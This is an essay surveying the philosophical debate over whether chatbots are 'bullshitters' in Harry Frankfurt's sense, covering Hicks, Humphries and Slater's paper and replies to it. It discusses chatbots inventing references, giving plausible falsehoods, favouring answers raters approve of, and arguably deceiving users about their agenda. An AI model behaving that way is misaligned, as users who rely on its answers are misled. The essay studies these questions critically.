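# Bullshit and careless speech: whether language models are indifferent to truth

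## Frankfurt's distinction between lying and indifference to truth

Philosophers use "bullshit" to mean speech whose speaker does not care whether it is true. This sense comes from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, first published as an essay in 1986 and then as a short book in 2005. According to Frankfurt, a liar has to pay attention to the facts because he wants to hide them, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, whether or not it is true.

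Since 2020, some philosophers and scientists have applied Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs write fluent, confident text, and the false parts are usually called "hallucinations". Critics of that word argue that "bullshit" fits better, because the programs produce true and false statements in the same way, without regard to whether they are true. Their claim depends partly on what Frankfurt meant and partly on how developers build chatbots.

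### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt started from an older word, humbug, which the philosopher Max Black had defined as a deceptive misrepresentation, "short of lying", of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided Founding Fathers. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country and a proper humility before God. He hardly cares what they believe about the Founders, and he is not lying, because he is not trying to make them believe anything about American history that he thinks is false.

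Black's definition suits the orator well, but Frankfurt thought it missed the essential thing, which he drew from an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein, disgusted, replied that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that the reaction is absurd and that the story may not be accurate, but he is interested in the charge that Pascal is "not even trying" to describe her feeling accurately. She is not lying, because she does feel bad, and she has not made a careless mistake, which would be a lapse in an effort to get something right.

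Frankfurt argues that bullshit can be carefully made. Some of the purest examples come from advertising, public relations and politics, where people use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word and image exactly right for its effect on the audience.

The fault in bullshit, then, lies in how people produce it. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may match the genuine article in every detail and is still a fake because of how it was made. A bullshitter can therefore be right often. Since an honest speaker can also be wrong often, a count of false statements is not enough by itself to identify bullshit.

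A liar is more constrained than a bullshitter. He must think he knows the truth, and he must fit his falsehood in with the true things his hearer already believes. Frankfurt quotes a character in an Eric Ambler novel whose father taught him, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Someone bullshitting his way through can invent the surrounding context as needed. Most people treat a statement's falsity as a reason not to make it, while someone who lies for the love of lying treats it as a reason to make it. The bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way. Frankfurt concluded that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are, but that is a claim about harm and needs separate evidence.

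### What the bullshitter hides

Frankfurt gives two accounts of what makes speech bullshit, and they do not quite agree. After the Pascal story, he writes that "indifference to how things really are" is of the essence of bullshit. This is a negative condition, since the speaker lacks a concern with truth. Some twenty pages later he adds a positive one, that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, and calls this his "only indispensably distinctive characteristic." The bullshitter passes himself off as someone trying to report the facts and hides that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him.

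The orator can satisfy both conditions, but on a fair reading Pascal satisfies only the negative one. She was trying to speak colourfully to a friend, and it is hard to believe that she was also hiding from him that she had not researched how dogs feel. If the positive condition is strictly necessary, one of Frankfurt's main examples of bullshit does not count as bullshit on his own account.

His remarks on the "bull session" suggest a position between the two. In a bull session people try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to see how it feels to say them, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to anything. Truth hardly constrains the talk, yet Frankfurt does not count it as bullshit, because no one pretends that it does. So indifference to truth is not enough to make something bullshit. But the speaker need not intend the pretence. Wittgenstein objected to Pascal's remark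 because he took it as purporting to describe something, and a remark can do that simply because of the setting in which someone makes it.

This middle reading goes a little beyond what Frankfurt wrote, and he warned at the start that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions would be "somewhat arbitrary". The reading still matters for chatbots, because their replies to factual questions clearly purport to inform, but it is far more doubtful that they have an agenda they could hide. Philosophers writing about ChatGPT have since split the concept along this line into "soft" bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead hearers about the speaker's agenda, and "hard" bullshit, which does.

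### Four clerks and one false sentence

Under the traditional definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement can still turn out to be true, as it does in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery when he thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

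Not every deception is a lie. A man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that her former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him last night. Philosophers call this paltering, which means misleading someone with a true statement.

Suppose a hotel guest asks the desk clerk about the town museum, and the clerk says, "It's open on Mondays." The museum is closed on Mondays. Four different clerks might say this.

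| The clerk | What lies behind the answer | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | Knows that the museum closes on Mondays, holds a grudge and wants to waste the guest's morning | Learning that the museum does open; the clerk would then have said that it was closed |
| Sincere but mistaken | Checked the museum's website an hour ago; the page was out of date | A correct page |
| Negligent | Wants to help, trusts a memory of last year's hours and leaves the new leaflet in the drawer | A look at the leaflet |
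| Bullshitter | Has no idea and wants to seem well informed | A different notion of what would impress the guest |

Only the liar meets the traditional definition of lying. The table also shows why the liar is, in Frankfurt's phrase, "responding to the truth." If the liar believed the facts were different, he would give a different answer. His answer is therefore truth-sensitive, as are the sincere clerk's and, less reliably, the negligent clerk's. The bullshitter would have given the same answer whatever the museum's hours.

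The guest cannot tell from a single answer which clerk is speaking. The negligent clerk and the bullshitter are the hardest to tell apart, since neither checked the facts. To separate them, one would have to hand each the leaflet and see whether he reads it, and even that test can mislead. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter will attend to the facts insofar as they bear on "getting away with what he says", so a clerk who fears a complaint to the manager may read the leaflet carefully and still not care about telling the guest the truth for its own sake.

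Some philosophers reject the traditional definition's boundary between lies and bullshit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Carson and Seana Shiffrin think a lie requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement, not that the speaker believes it is false. On their view, the bullshitting clerk, who asserts without qualification something on which he has no opinion, is also a liar. Both views depend on what the speaker believes or fails to believe, which makes either word difficult to apply to a machine.

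### How developers make a chatbot

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or word-piece (a "token") that might come next. To train it, developers feed in a passage of existing text, compare the model's probabilities with the token that in fact follows, and adjust its internal numbers (parameters) to make that token slightly more probable. They repeat this step an enormous number of times. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of words, including all of English Wikipedia, according to the philosopher Raphaël Millière in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020). To produce text, the program picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the function again on the result, until the reply is complete.

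In next-token prediction, training on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" adjusts the model to make "Canberra" more probable. Training on a web page that wrongly names Sydney makes "Sydney" more probable in the same way. Nothing in the procedure marks either page as correct. The model will still tend towards "Canberra", because most people who write about the Australian capital know what it is.

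A model fresh from this stage continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training, which means all the training that comes afterwards, turns it into something that answers users. Typically, people write example answers for the model to imitate, and then developers apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI describes how its trainers ranked several replies to the same message. The company used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores replies roughly as the trainers would, and then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to produce replies that score well.

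This training can have a large effect. TechTalks' *What to (not) expect from OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2022) reports OpenAI's own finding that an early model trained this way, with only 1.3 billion parameters, often followed instructions better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In RLHF, truth affects training through the people who rank the replies, who can prefer the correct one if they know the subject but may otherwise choose one that only looks correct. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". One reason was that "there's currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning. Another was that a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. On the day of the launch, MIT Technology Review (2022) wrote that there was no way to train a large language model to tell fact from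 fiction.

That sentence dates from 2022, and developers have since added post-training that rewards correct answers, or admissions of not knowing, over false ones. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international panel's assessment, reports that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training as a whole. An argument about indifference to truth that describes only next-token prediction therefore leaves out part of how developers make current chatbots.

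### How the label reached chatbots

Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they do not understand, and he had in mind public figures and citizens who feel obliged to hold an opinion on everything. A program that replies to whatever a user types is in a similar position, and writers noticed this before ChatGPT existed. Millière called GPT-3 "an artificial bullshit engine" in September 2020. In late November 2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, by Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess, used the phrase "bullshit generator" to describe Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text. Meta withdrew the model's public demonstration after three days.

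ChatGPT came out the next day, and within about a week Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his student Sayash Kapoor had published AI as Normal Technology's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*. Developers train these models, they wrote, "to produce plausible text, not true statements". They asked ChatGPT some basic questions about information security and got answers that mostly sounded plausible and were wrong. They still thought it was useful when the user can easily check the answer, as in debugging code, when truth doesn't matter, as in fiction, and for tasks such as translation, where the training text itself provides a kind of ground truth. They also wrote that language models seem to pick up some ability to discern truth as a by-product of learning to sound convincing, and that a model asked by researchers to grade its own answers did far better than chance. People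 who borrowed the phrase "bullshit generator" tended to leave out this caveat.

The phrase "bullshit generator" spread quickly. Narayanan discussed it in January 2023 in The Markup's interview *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023), and two days later it appeared in a Business Insider headline, *Princeton computer science professor says don't panic over 'bullshit generator' ChatGPT* (2023). By November, the Cambridge computer scientist Alan Blackwell had used it in the title of *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* (2023).

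These early uses changed Frankfurt's idea slightly. Millière, like Narayanan and Kapoor, gave Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech "intended to persuade" without regard for truth. Frankfurt's essay does not require persuasion, and adding it makes the definition hard to apply to GPT-3, which Millière went on to say has no intention to deceive or convince anybody.

In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu rejected the term "hallucination" because it implies perception, which a language model does not have. They thought "confabulation", the medical term for filling a gap in memory with an invention one takes for a recollection, was closer, but it still implies a malfunction. ChatGPT is working as designed when it gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, because its makers built it to produce plausible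 replies. Bergstrom and Ogbunu accepted that bullshit requires an intention, but attributed that intention to the designers, who build a system to impress its users "without taking care to maximize the truth" of what it produces. The linguist Mark Liberman later described much the same idea as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, on Language Log.

The label "bullshit" still applies if the intention is attributed to the designers, but the charge then concerns the conduct of companies, and what a model is like inside becomes almost irrelevant. By Bergstrom and Ogbunu's own wording, the charge weakens as a company takes more care over truth.

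The day after the Undark essay, the programmer Simon Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023) that the public needs a plain warning more than exact terminology. This is reasonable advice to users, but "lie" implies that the model has beliefs and intentions, which is disputed.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions in the dispute. Philosophical argument can clarify what a machine would have to be like for the word "bullshit" to apply. Training objectives show which answers developers reward. Measurements inside a model can show whether it holds information about what is true, and behavioural tests can show whether its answers follow that information. Experiments on readers, recorded cases and the law help answer what people come to believe or pass on, and who is answerable when that information is wrong.

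## The argument that chatbots are bullshitters, and the replies

The most widely discussed philosophical argument for calling chatbots bullshitters is "ChatGPT is bullshit", published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024 by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow. They were sure that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and suggested more cautiously that it may also produce hard bullshit. Several philosophers have since replied, some disputing the paper's account of chatbots and others its account of bullshit.

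### The definitions

"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It calls bullshit hard if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and soft if he does not. Frankfurt's remark that the bullshitter always misrepresents what he is up to therefore defines only hard bullshit.

Hicks and his colleagues use Frankfurt's own writing to defend this change. Besides the Pascal story, they cite his discussion of Marlboro advertisements suggesting that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Everybody expects such suggestions from advertisers, so it is odd to think they were pretending to believe this one. Frankfurt also wrote, in a 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that indifference to truth is "extremely dangerous" because civilised life depends on respect for the difference between true and false. Someone who talks for the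 sake of talking, without a hidden agenda, can damage that respect too. In the same reply, Frankfurt allowed that there is more than one kind of bullshit.

This is a fair reading of Frankfurt, but it makes soft bullshit very easy to produce. The speaker only has to lack concern for the truth, as a great many things do.

### The argument by cases

The case for soft bullshit has five steps:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
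2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, its design directs them at producing convincing text, so again it does not intend to convey truths.
4. A speaker that does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to whether its statements are true.
5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its statements, and is at least a soft bullshitter.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Step 3 relies on next-token prediction. Hicks and his colleagues accept that such prediction makes ChatGPT more accurate than guessing, since true sentences are often likely ones. They compare ChatGPT to a skilled human bullshitter, who mixes in truths to make the rest convincing.

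The argument depends mostly on step 4. One difficulty the authors see is that a rock does not intend to convey truths either, yet it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces typically meaningful text and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers.

That answers the objection about rocks, but not a similar one about actors. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, points out that a person rehearsing a play or singing a song is also indifferent to the truth of the words, but is not bullshitting. A defender of the argument can reply that nobody takes an actor to be reporting facts, whereas a chatbot's answer to a factual question purports to inform. Frankfurt left the bull session out of his category for much the same reason. If the definition of soft bullshit required that the speech purport to inform,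 it would exclude actors and still cover chatbots.

Even then it would cover too much. A digital thermometer that displays 21 °C purports to inform. It has no intentions, so it does not intend to convey truths, and by step 4 it is indifferent to the truth of its readings. Yet nobody would call the reading bullshit, because the manufacturer made the display depend on the temperature. So lacking an intention to convey truths is not enough to make something bullshit. How the output depends on the facts also matters.

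Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, makes a similar point with a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, and this helps a walker find geographic north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. He concludes that calling the model indifferent to truth is misleading, although it tracks truth only indirectly, and how accurately depends on its training data and later adjustments. The analogy also suggests that next-token prediction is a poor guide where the most common thing to write is false, just as a compass is of little use near the poles, where magnetic and geographic north diverge.

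"Indifferent" can mean that something doesn't care about the truth, or that its output doesn't vary with the truth. The bullshitting hotel clerk is indifferent in both senses, which is why the distinction seldom matters when we talk about people. The thermometer is indifferent only in the first sense. The argument by cases shows at most that ChatGPT doesn't care about the truth. Whether its answers vary with the truth is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models and between topics.

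Hicks and his colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Where ChatGPT tracks truth, they write, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". The indirectness does not matter much, since thermometers are indirect too, but "incidentally" matters more. A politician who says whatever is popular will say many true things, but he will also say popular things that are false. If a chatbot is accurate only as a by-product of sounding human, its accuracy is fragile in the same way. But a developer who rewards correct answers in post-training is making the chatbot more accurate on purpose. Hicks and his colleagues mentioned one such effort, OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step. They doubted that it would completely solve the problem, or that the result would still be a language model rather than "some broader form of AI". That leaves room for a system with different training to escape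 the charge.

### Whether indifference needs a subject

A common objection is that only something capable of caring about truth can be indifferent to it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on Springer Nature's site for researchers, says that the charge misapplies Frankfurt's concept to a system that is not an agent. According to its summary, the real danger is AI that simulates expertise without logical grounding. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* calls the charge a category error because Frankfurt's framework presupposes epistemic agency, roughly the capacity to form beliefs and be answerable for them. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, which defends the use of AI in universities, objects that the word "bullshit" confuses human intent with the "statistical, accuracy-driven nature" of these systems. But "accuracy-driven" is a doubtful description, because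 next-token prediction rewards matching existing text whether or not that text is correct.

Ordinary speech gives the objection some support. Calling a man indifferent to music suggests that he could have taken an interest in it. Frankfurt's criticism likewise assumes that the bullshitter could have cared about the truth and didn't, and nobody can blame a program in that way.

The opposing view is that a process can be indifferent to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". On its account, a system produces bullshit if its training rewards it for appearing convincing and ignores accuracy, whether or not the system has a mind. The notion is coherent and explains why someone might apply the word to machines. It is further from Frankfurt than *The Polite Liar* suggests, since he thought a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is doing.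 The charge also depends on the reward, so a system whose developers reward accuracy as well as style does not fit the description, or fits it only partly.

Routledge argues that bullshit needs a subject because Frankfurt was making a moral point about people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for truth, and so threaten institutions that depend on respect for it. Without the motive, he thinks, the concept "collapses". This seems too strong, since Pascal, one of Frankfurt's main examples, had no evident ulterior motive. Routledge's example of the actor is a better objection than his appeal to motive, because it doesn't depend on which of Frankfurt's two accounts is right.

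The agency objection succeeds against the blame that usually comes with the word "bullshit". It is weaker against soft bullshit as a description, because "ChatGPT is bullshit" defines soft bullshit so that a program without a mind could produce it. But if the word only describes a process, the description has to be accurate, and a lack of intentions doesn't settle whether it is.

### Users, makers and the "bullshit machine"

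Hicks and his colleagues also argue that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" even if it is not a hard bullshitter itself. Here the bullshitter is the user, who wants readers to believe the text but doesn't care whether it is true. Their main example is a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. Frankfurt held that bullshit remains bullshit when someone repeats it, as long as whoever first said it didn't care whether it was true.

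"ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that this leaves something out, because people can also produce bullshit with a pen, which nobody calls a bullshit machine. It gives the example of student papers full of impressive words taken from a thesaurus, which may be bullshit without making the thesaurus a bullshit artist. The paper suggests that ChatGPT falls somewhere between a pen, which creates nothing unless a person directs it, and a human bullshitter, who can start on his own initiative. ChatGPT is more like an originator than a pen is, because it composes the sentences.

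The student example is persuasive because the student is at fault, but many users are not. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects because she wants to know, and then checks the answer with a pharmacist. She cares about the truth, so if the chatbot's answer is still bullshit, the indifference must lie in the program or in the company that made it. The Glasgow paper notes that creators have agency as well as users, but it says much less about the creators' attitude to truth. Judging that attitude would require looking at what a company does about accuracy, as with Bergstrom and Ogbunu's version of the charge.

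### The case for hard bullshit

Hicks and his colleagues do not think ChatGPT has intentions in precisely the way humans do, but they think that, in a "robust, although perhaps not literal" sense, it intends to deceive people about its agenda. They give two arguments for this.

One argument is based on ChatGPT's function. Some philosophers of mind hold that functions which arise through selection are directed at a goal in much the way that intentions are, and developers refined ChatGPT by a process similar to artificial selection. According to the paper, ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, so it is directed at seeming to be a normal conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda. Because it is not one, it misrepresents its enterprise, as Frankfurt's stricter account requires.

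The difficulty is deciding what the function is. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, the full article behind his shorter piece, distinguishes several philosophical models of function and draws on two in particular. In Larry Wright's 1973 model, a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2010) tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers develop and pass on to users.

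Neither model clearly implies that a chatbot's function is imitation. Companies keep developing chatbots largely because customers find the answers useful, and the companies invite the public to ask questions and rely, at least to some extent, on the replies. If so, informing people is part of the function, and a false answer is a malfunction. Defenders of the hard-bullshit claim can reply that customers sometimes reward a pleasing answer over a correct one, in which case the function is mixed. That is plausible, but weaker than the paper's claim.

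The other argument uses Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a complicated system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps to predict its behaviour. Hicks and his colleagues argue that treating ChatGPT as if it wanted to convey truths leads to bad predictions, and that treating it as if it wanted to pass for a person makes it easier to predict what it will do, including when it will convey falsehoods.

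This argument makes the claim testable. Assuming that a chatbot wants to tell the truth correctly predicts that it will name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but may wrongly predict that it will admit when it cannot find a source. Which stance works better depends on the model and the kind of question, and further training can change the answer. "ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that the case for ChatGPT as a hard bullshitter relies on controversial views of mind and meaning, but still holds that the output is hard bullshit because there is an attempt to deceive "somewhere along the line". The student with the essay is attempting to deceive, but it is hard to see who is attempting to deceive the patient who asked about side effects.

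### What is wrong with "hallucination"

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also argues for replacing the word "hallucination", and it rejects "confabulation" too. Its reasons for dropping "hallucination" are largely those of Bergstrom and Ogbunu: the program perceives nothing, and a false answer is not a malfunction, because it comes from the same process as a true one. The paper adds that the word lets companies blame the model for errors instead of taking responsibility.

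The point about the process is a good reason to avoid "hallucination", but not to prefer "bullshit". Any fallible method produces its errors in the same way as its successes. The sincere hotel clerk follows the same procedure whether the museum's website is right or out of date, and he isn't bullshitting in either case.

*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* turns another of their arguments against them. It says that "bullshit", like "hallucination", carries over assumptions about minds, because it presupposes agency, a stance towards knowledge and a motivational indifference to truth. The definition of soft bullshit avoids most of these assumptions, but readers of a headline may not understand the word in that technical sense.

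Hicks and his colleagues also claimed that calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" leads people to try the wrong fix. If a chatbot were misperceiving, connecting it to reliable sources should help, and they thought such attempts had failed. When researchers connected ChatGPT to the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha, it improved only moderately on simple mathematical questions, partly because it often couldn't put a problem in a form that Wolfram Alpha could process. The model generates a database query the same way it generates any other text, so the query can be wrong, or the model can misinterpret the result.

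Those tests date from 2023 and show only that the connection worked badly then. A sincere but clumsy researcher might also ask a database the wrong question. If better-trained models use the sources they consult well, the authors' own reasoning supports "fix the inputs" as a remedy.

Critics also dispute whether calling chatbots bullshitters is useful. *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (Tigard, 2025) asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. Tigard answers that this requires understanding how the models work and what they produce, as well as being able to recognise bullshit. Routledge objects that Tigard, like David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan in another 2025 reply, fails to address the Glasgow argument on its own terms or does so only in part. Tigard's question is still fair, because the Glasgow case for the word rested partly on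 its effects on the public and policymakers.

Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the word "bullshit" might dissuade students from using the technology, and said he had recently seen many more C and D marks, most likely because of AI. Routledge thinks this approach is counterproductive. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, and argues that universities should teach students to question its output instead of trying to frighten them off. He would also prefer narrower words, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis. The survey does not show that the word "bullshit" had no effect, since nobody knows what the figure would have been without it. But a label for all output doesn't help students tell good answers from bad ones.

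### Whether chatbots mean or assert anything

The general definition of bullshit requires a speaker who is indifferent to the truth of an utterance. If a chatbot's output states nothing, it has no truth to be indifferent to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs are meaningless, because words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and the models cannot have intentions of the right kind.

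They support the claim about intentions with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that a flying mammal is stuck there. Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the sports equipment, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. What she said therefore depends at least partly on what she intended. The same is true of all words, they argue, because marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and could belong to any number of possible languages. On their view, speakers need not think consciously about any of this.

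The claim about models starts from how they process text. A model receives numbered tokens, which often do not correspond to meaningful units, and converts them into vectors, or lists of numbers. Developers can train the same kind of program on protein sequences or brain scans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that nothing in the program identifies its vectors as representing language. They add that it gives "bat" the same vector in both senses, but this is true only at the input stage. The models behind current chatbots recalculate each token's vector from the surrounding words, layer by layer, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that separating the two senses does not by itself make a vector refer to animals.

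Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen hold that what a name refers to depends on facts outside the speaker. Someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence can still refer to him, because she got the name from people who used it for him. They argue that a language model acquires names from a community in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Saul Kripke. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, so to refer to him, a hearer has to intend to use the name as others do. But the aardvark's owner changes the reference by forming a new intention, and it is not obvious that a system without intentions could change it in that way.

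Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves a text, while a model responds only to statistical patterns. If every English word had meant something different but the patterns among the words had stayed the same, training would have produced the same model.

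The photocopier comparison also affects the bullshit charge. If the meaning of a sentence can pass from human authors to a chatbot's output, perhaps some of their care for its truth can too. A sentence naming Canberra as the capital goes back to many people who knew that it was, while an invented book title goes back to nobody who cared whether the book existed. On that view, some of a chatbot's output would be bullshit and some would not, whereas "ChatGPT is bullshit" claims that ChatGPT is bullshitting whenever it produces output.

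Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They compare the output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call what she reads into it "ersatz meaning". Hicks and his colleagues had similarly written that people can talk as if ChatGPT expressed propositions even if it expresses none, a proposal they took from Fintan Mallory's "fictionalism" about chatbots. But if the speaker is a useful fiction, then so is the speaker's indifference to truth. The choice between imagining a careful informant and imagining a bullshitter then depends on which fiction serves readers better.

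Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, allows that models may have many attitudes, including knowledge about the world, but denies that they can assert anything. He reserves "assertion" for speech in which people pass on knowledge by giving their word. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, he holds that such speech requires speakers to cooperate with their hearers by considering what they want to find out and trying to get it right for them. He calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that anyone who receives it in a conversation owes it in return. People who walk away from someone in mid-sentence owe an apology or an explanation, but people who close a browser tab while a chatbot is replying owe neither. He infers that people owe chatbots no discursive respect, and therefore that chatbots have none for people.

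The inference is open to doubt. Almotahari suggests that people owe chatbots nothing because chatbots cannot suffer the harm of being made to "feel small". That alone would explain the lack of obligation. A program without feelings might still be reliably disposed to work out what a user wants to know and answer correctly. Almotahari would say that such a program passes on knowledge without giving its word, perhaps as a reliable clock does. That may be enough for someone who only wants a correct answer.

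Almotahari's view implies that calling a chatbot a bullshitter may credit it with too much understanding. A typical human bullshitter understands that people should assert only what is true, but ignores this norm. Almotahari compares truth to winning in chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but did not know that players try to win, would not understand winning. He argues that language models likewise lack a competent grasp of truth, because they cannot regulate what they assert by it. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), by contrast, says that calling chatbot output bullshit "dovetails" with recognising that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions. The two positions are compatible if bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, but not if it requires disregarding a norm that one understands.

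*Chatbot apologies* also argues that, even if chatbots can speak, the charge does not fit everything they say. People do not expect an apology to track truth the way an assertion does, so it makes little sense to condemn one for being indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's exact sense. One could stretch the concept to cover apologies made with no regard for who did what to whom, but then, as the article says, whether they count as bullshit depends on what people decide to mean by the word. The same limit applies to a poem or bedtime story that a user requested. Fisher's *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024) applies the charge more narrowly, to replies to fact-seeking questions.

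## Other definitions of bullshit, tested on chatbot answers

Hicks and his colleagues based their argument on Frankfurt's definition. Philosophers have since proposed many others, and Zubia Landa (2025) notes in *On bullshit and lies* that they have yet to agree on one. Under some definitions, every answer a chatbot gives to a factual question is bullshit. Under others, only its bad answers are, and under a few, hardly any are.

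Two answers from the same chatbot show how the definitions differ. A student asks for a journal article on how tourists choose museums, and the chatbot gives a plausible author, title, journal and year, but the article doesn't exist. The student then asks where Frankfurt's essay on bullshit first appeared, and the chatbot correctly names the journal *Raritan* and the year 1986. In this example, the chatbot looked nothing up and produced both answers purely by predicting tokens.

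Many of the definitions refer to what a speaker cares about or believes. Hicks and his colleagues treat a speaker with no concern for truth at all as indifferent to it. Someone who rejects that step can deny that several of these definitions apply to chatbots.

### Unclarifiable and evasive text

G. A. Cohen's 2002 reply to Frankfurt drew on his reading of French Marxists of Louis Althusser's school. Their ideas had a surface appeal, but he often could not work out whether they were true. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, reports that Cohen vouched for at least some of these writers as honest thinkers, so indifference to truth could not be what was wrong with their work. Cohen located the fault in the text, which he called bullshit if it is obscure and nobody can make it clear without changing what the writer said.

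Neither of the chatbot's answers is bullshit in this sense. The invented reference is clear enough for the student to look for the article and find nothing. Cohen's definition better fits vague, profound-sounding prose, which much simpler programs were writing before ChatGPT. In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues tested people's reactions to sentences that programs such as the "New Age Bullshit Generator" had assembled at random.

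Cohen thought Frankfurt's account was right about everyday life but that academic writing needed another one, so a follower of Cohen can still call the invented reference bullshit on Frankfurt's grounds.

Thomas Carson's objection to Frankfurt is more direct, because he describes bullshitters who do care whether their statements are true. One is an anti-abortion politician who is asked whether she would nominate supporters of *Roe v. Wade* to the US Supreme Court. She does not want to lose voters, so she replies that there are many things to consider, that the Court is a venerable institution and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. She takes care to say nothing false while avoiding the question.

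A chatbot could respond to the student in much the same way, accurately saying that the literature on tourism is large and that it is useful to consult several journals. The invented reference has a different fault, since it answers the question directly. Carson's example therefore does not settle whether either answer is bullshit, and he doubts that a single definition covers every case. But the example suggests that a chatbot's answers could contain some bullshit even if every false statement were removed.

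### Indifference to the question

Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, restate an account they first gave in 2017, partly in response to Carson. People in a conversation often try to answer a question together, such as when the bus leaves. Philosophers of language call this the question under discussion. On the 2017 account, a speaker bullshits if she offers an answer to such a question and cares neither about giving an answer that her evidence suggests is true nor about giving one that it suggests is false. The second half of this condition excludes a liar who sets out to give a false answer. The politician counts as a bullshitter because she cares whether her sentences are true but not whether they answer the question.

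If a complete lack of concern for truth is enough, both of the chatbot's answers are bullshit. Even the correct answer, *Raritan*, counts, because the definition depends on the speaker's attitude.

Cova thinks this definition covers too much. He imagines a student who does not care whether his teacher's interpretation of a Great Philosopher is right, but gives the expected answer in an exam to pass. The 2017 definition counts this as bullshitting, which Cova finds very strange. A chatbot after RLHF is rather like this student, because the training adjusts it towards answers that people rate highly. If the student is not bullshitting, a chatbot's correct answers are not bullshit merely because its training rewarded approval. But the cases differ in that a teacher knows exam answers are a performance, while someone who asks a chatbot for a source wants to know what the source is.

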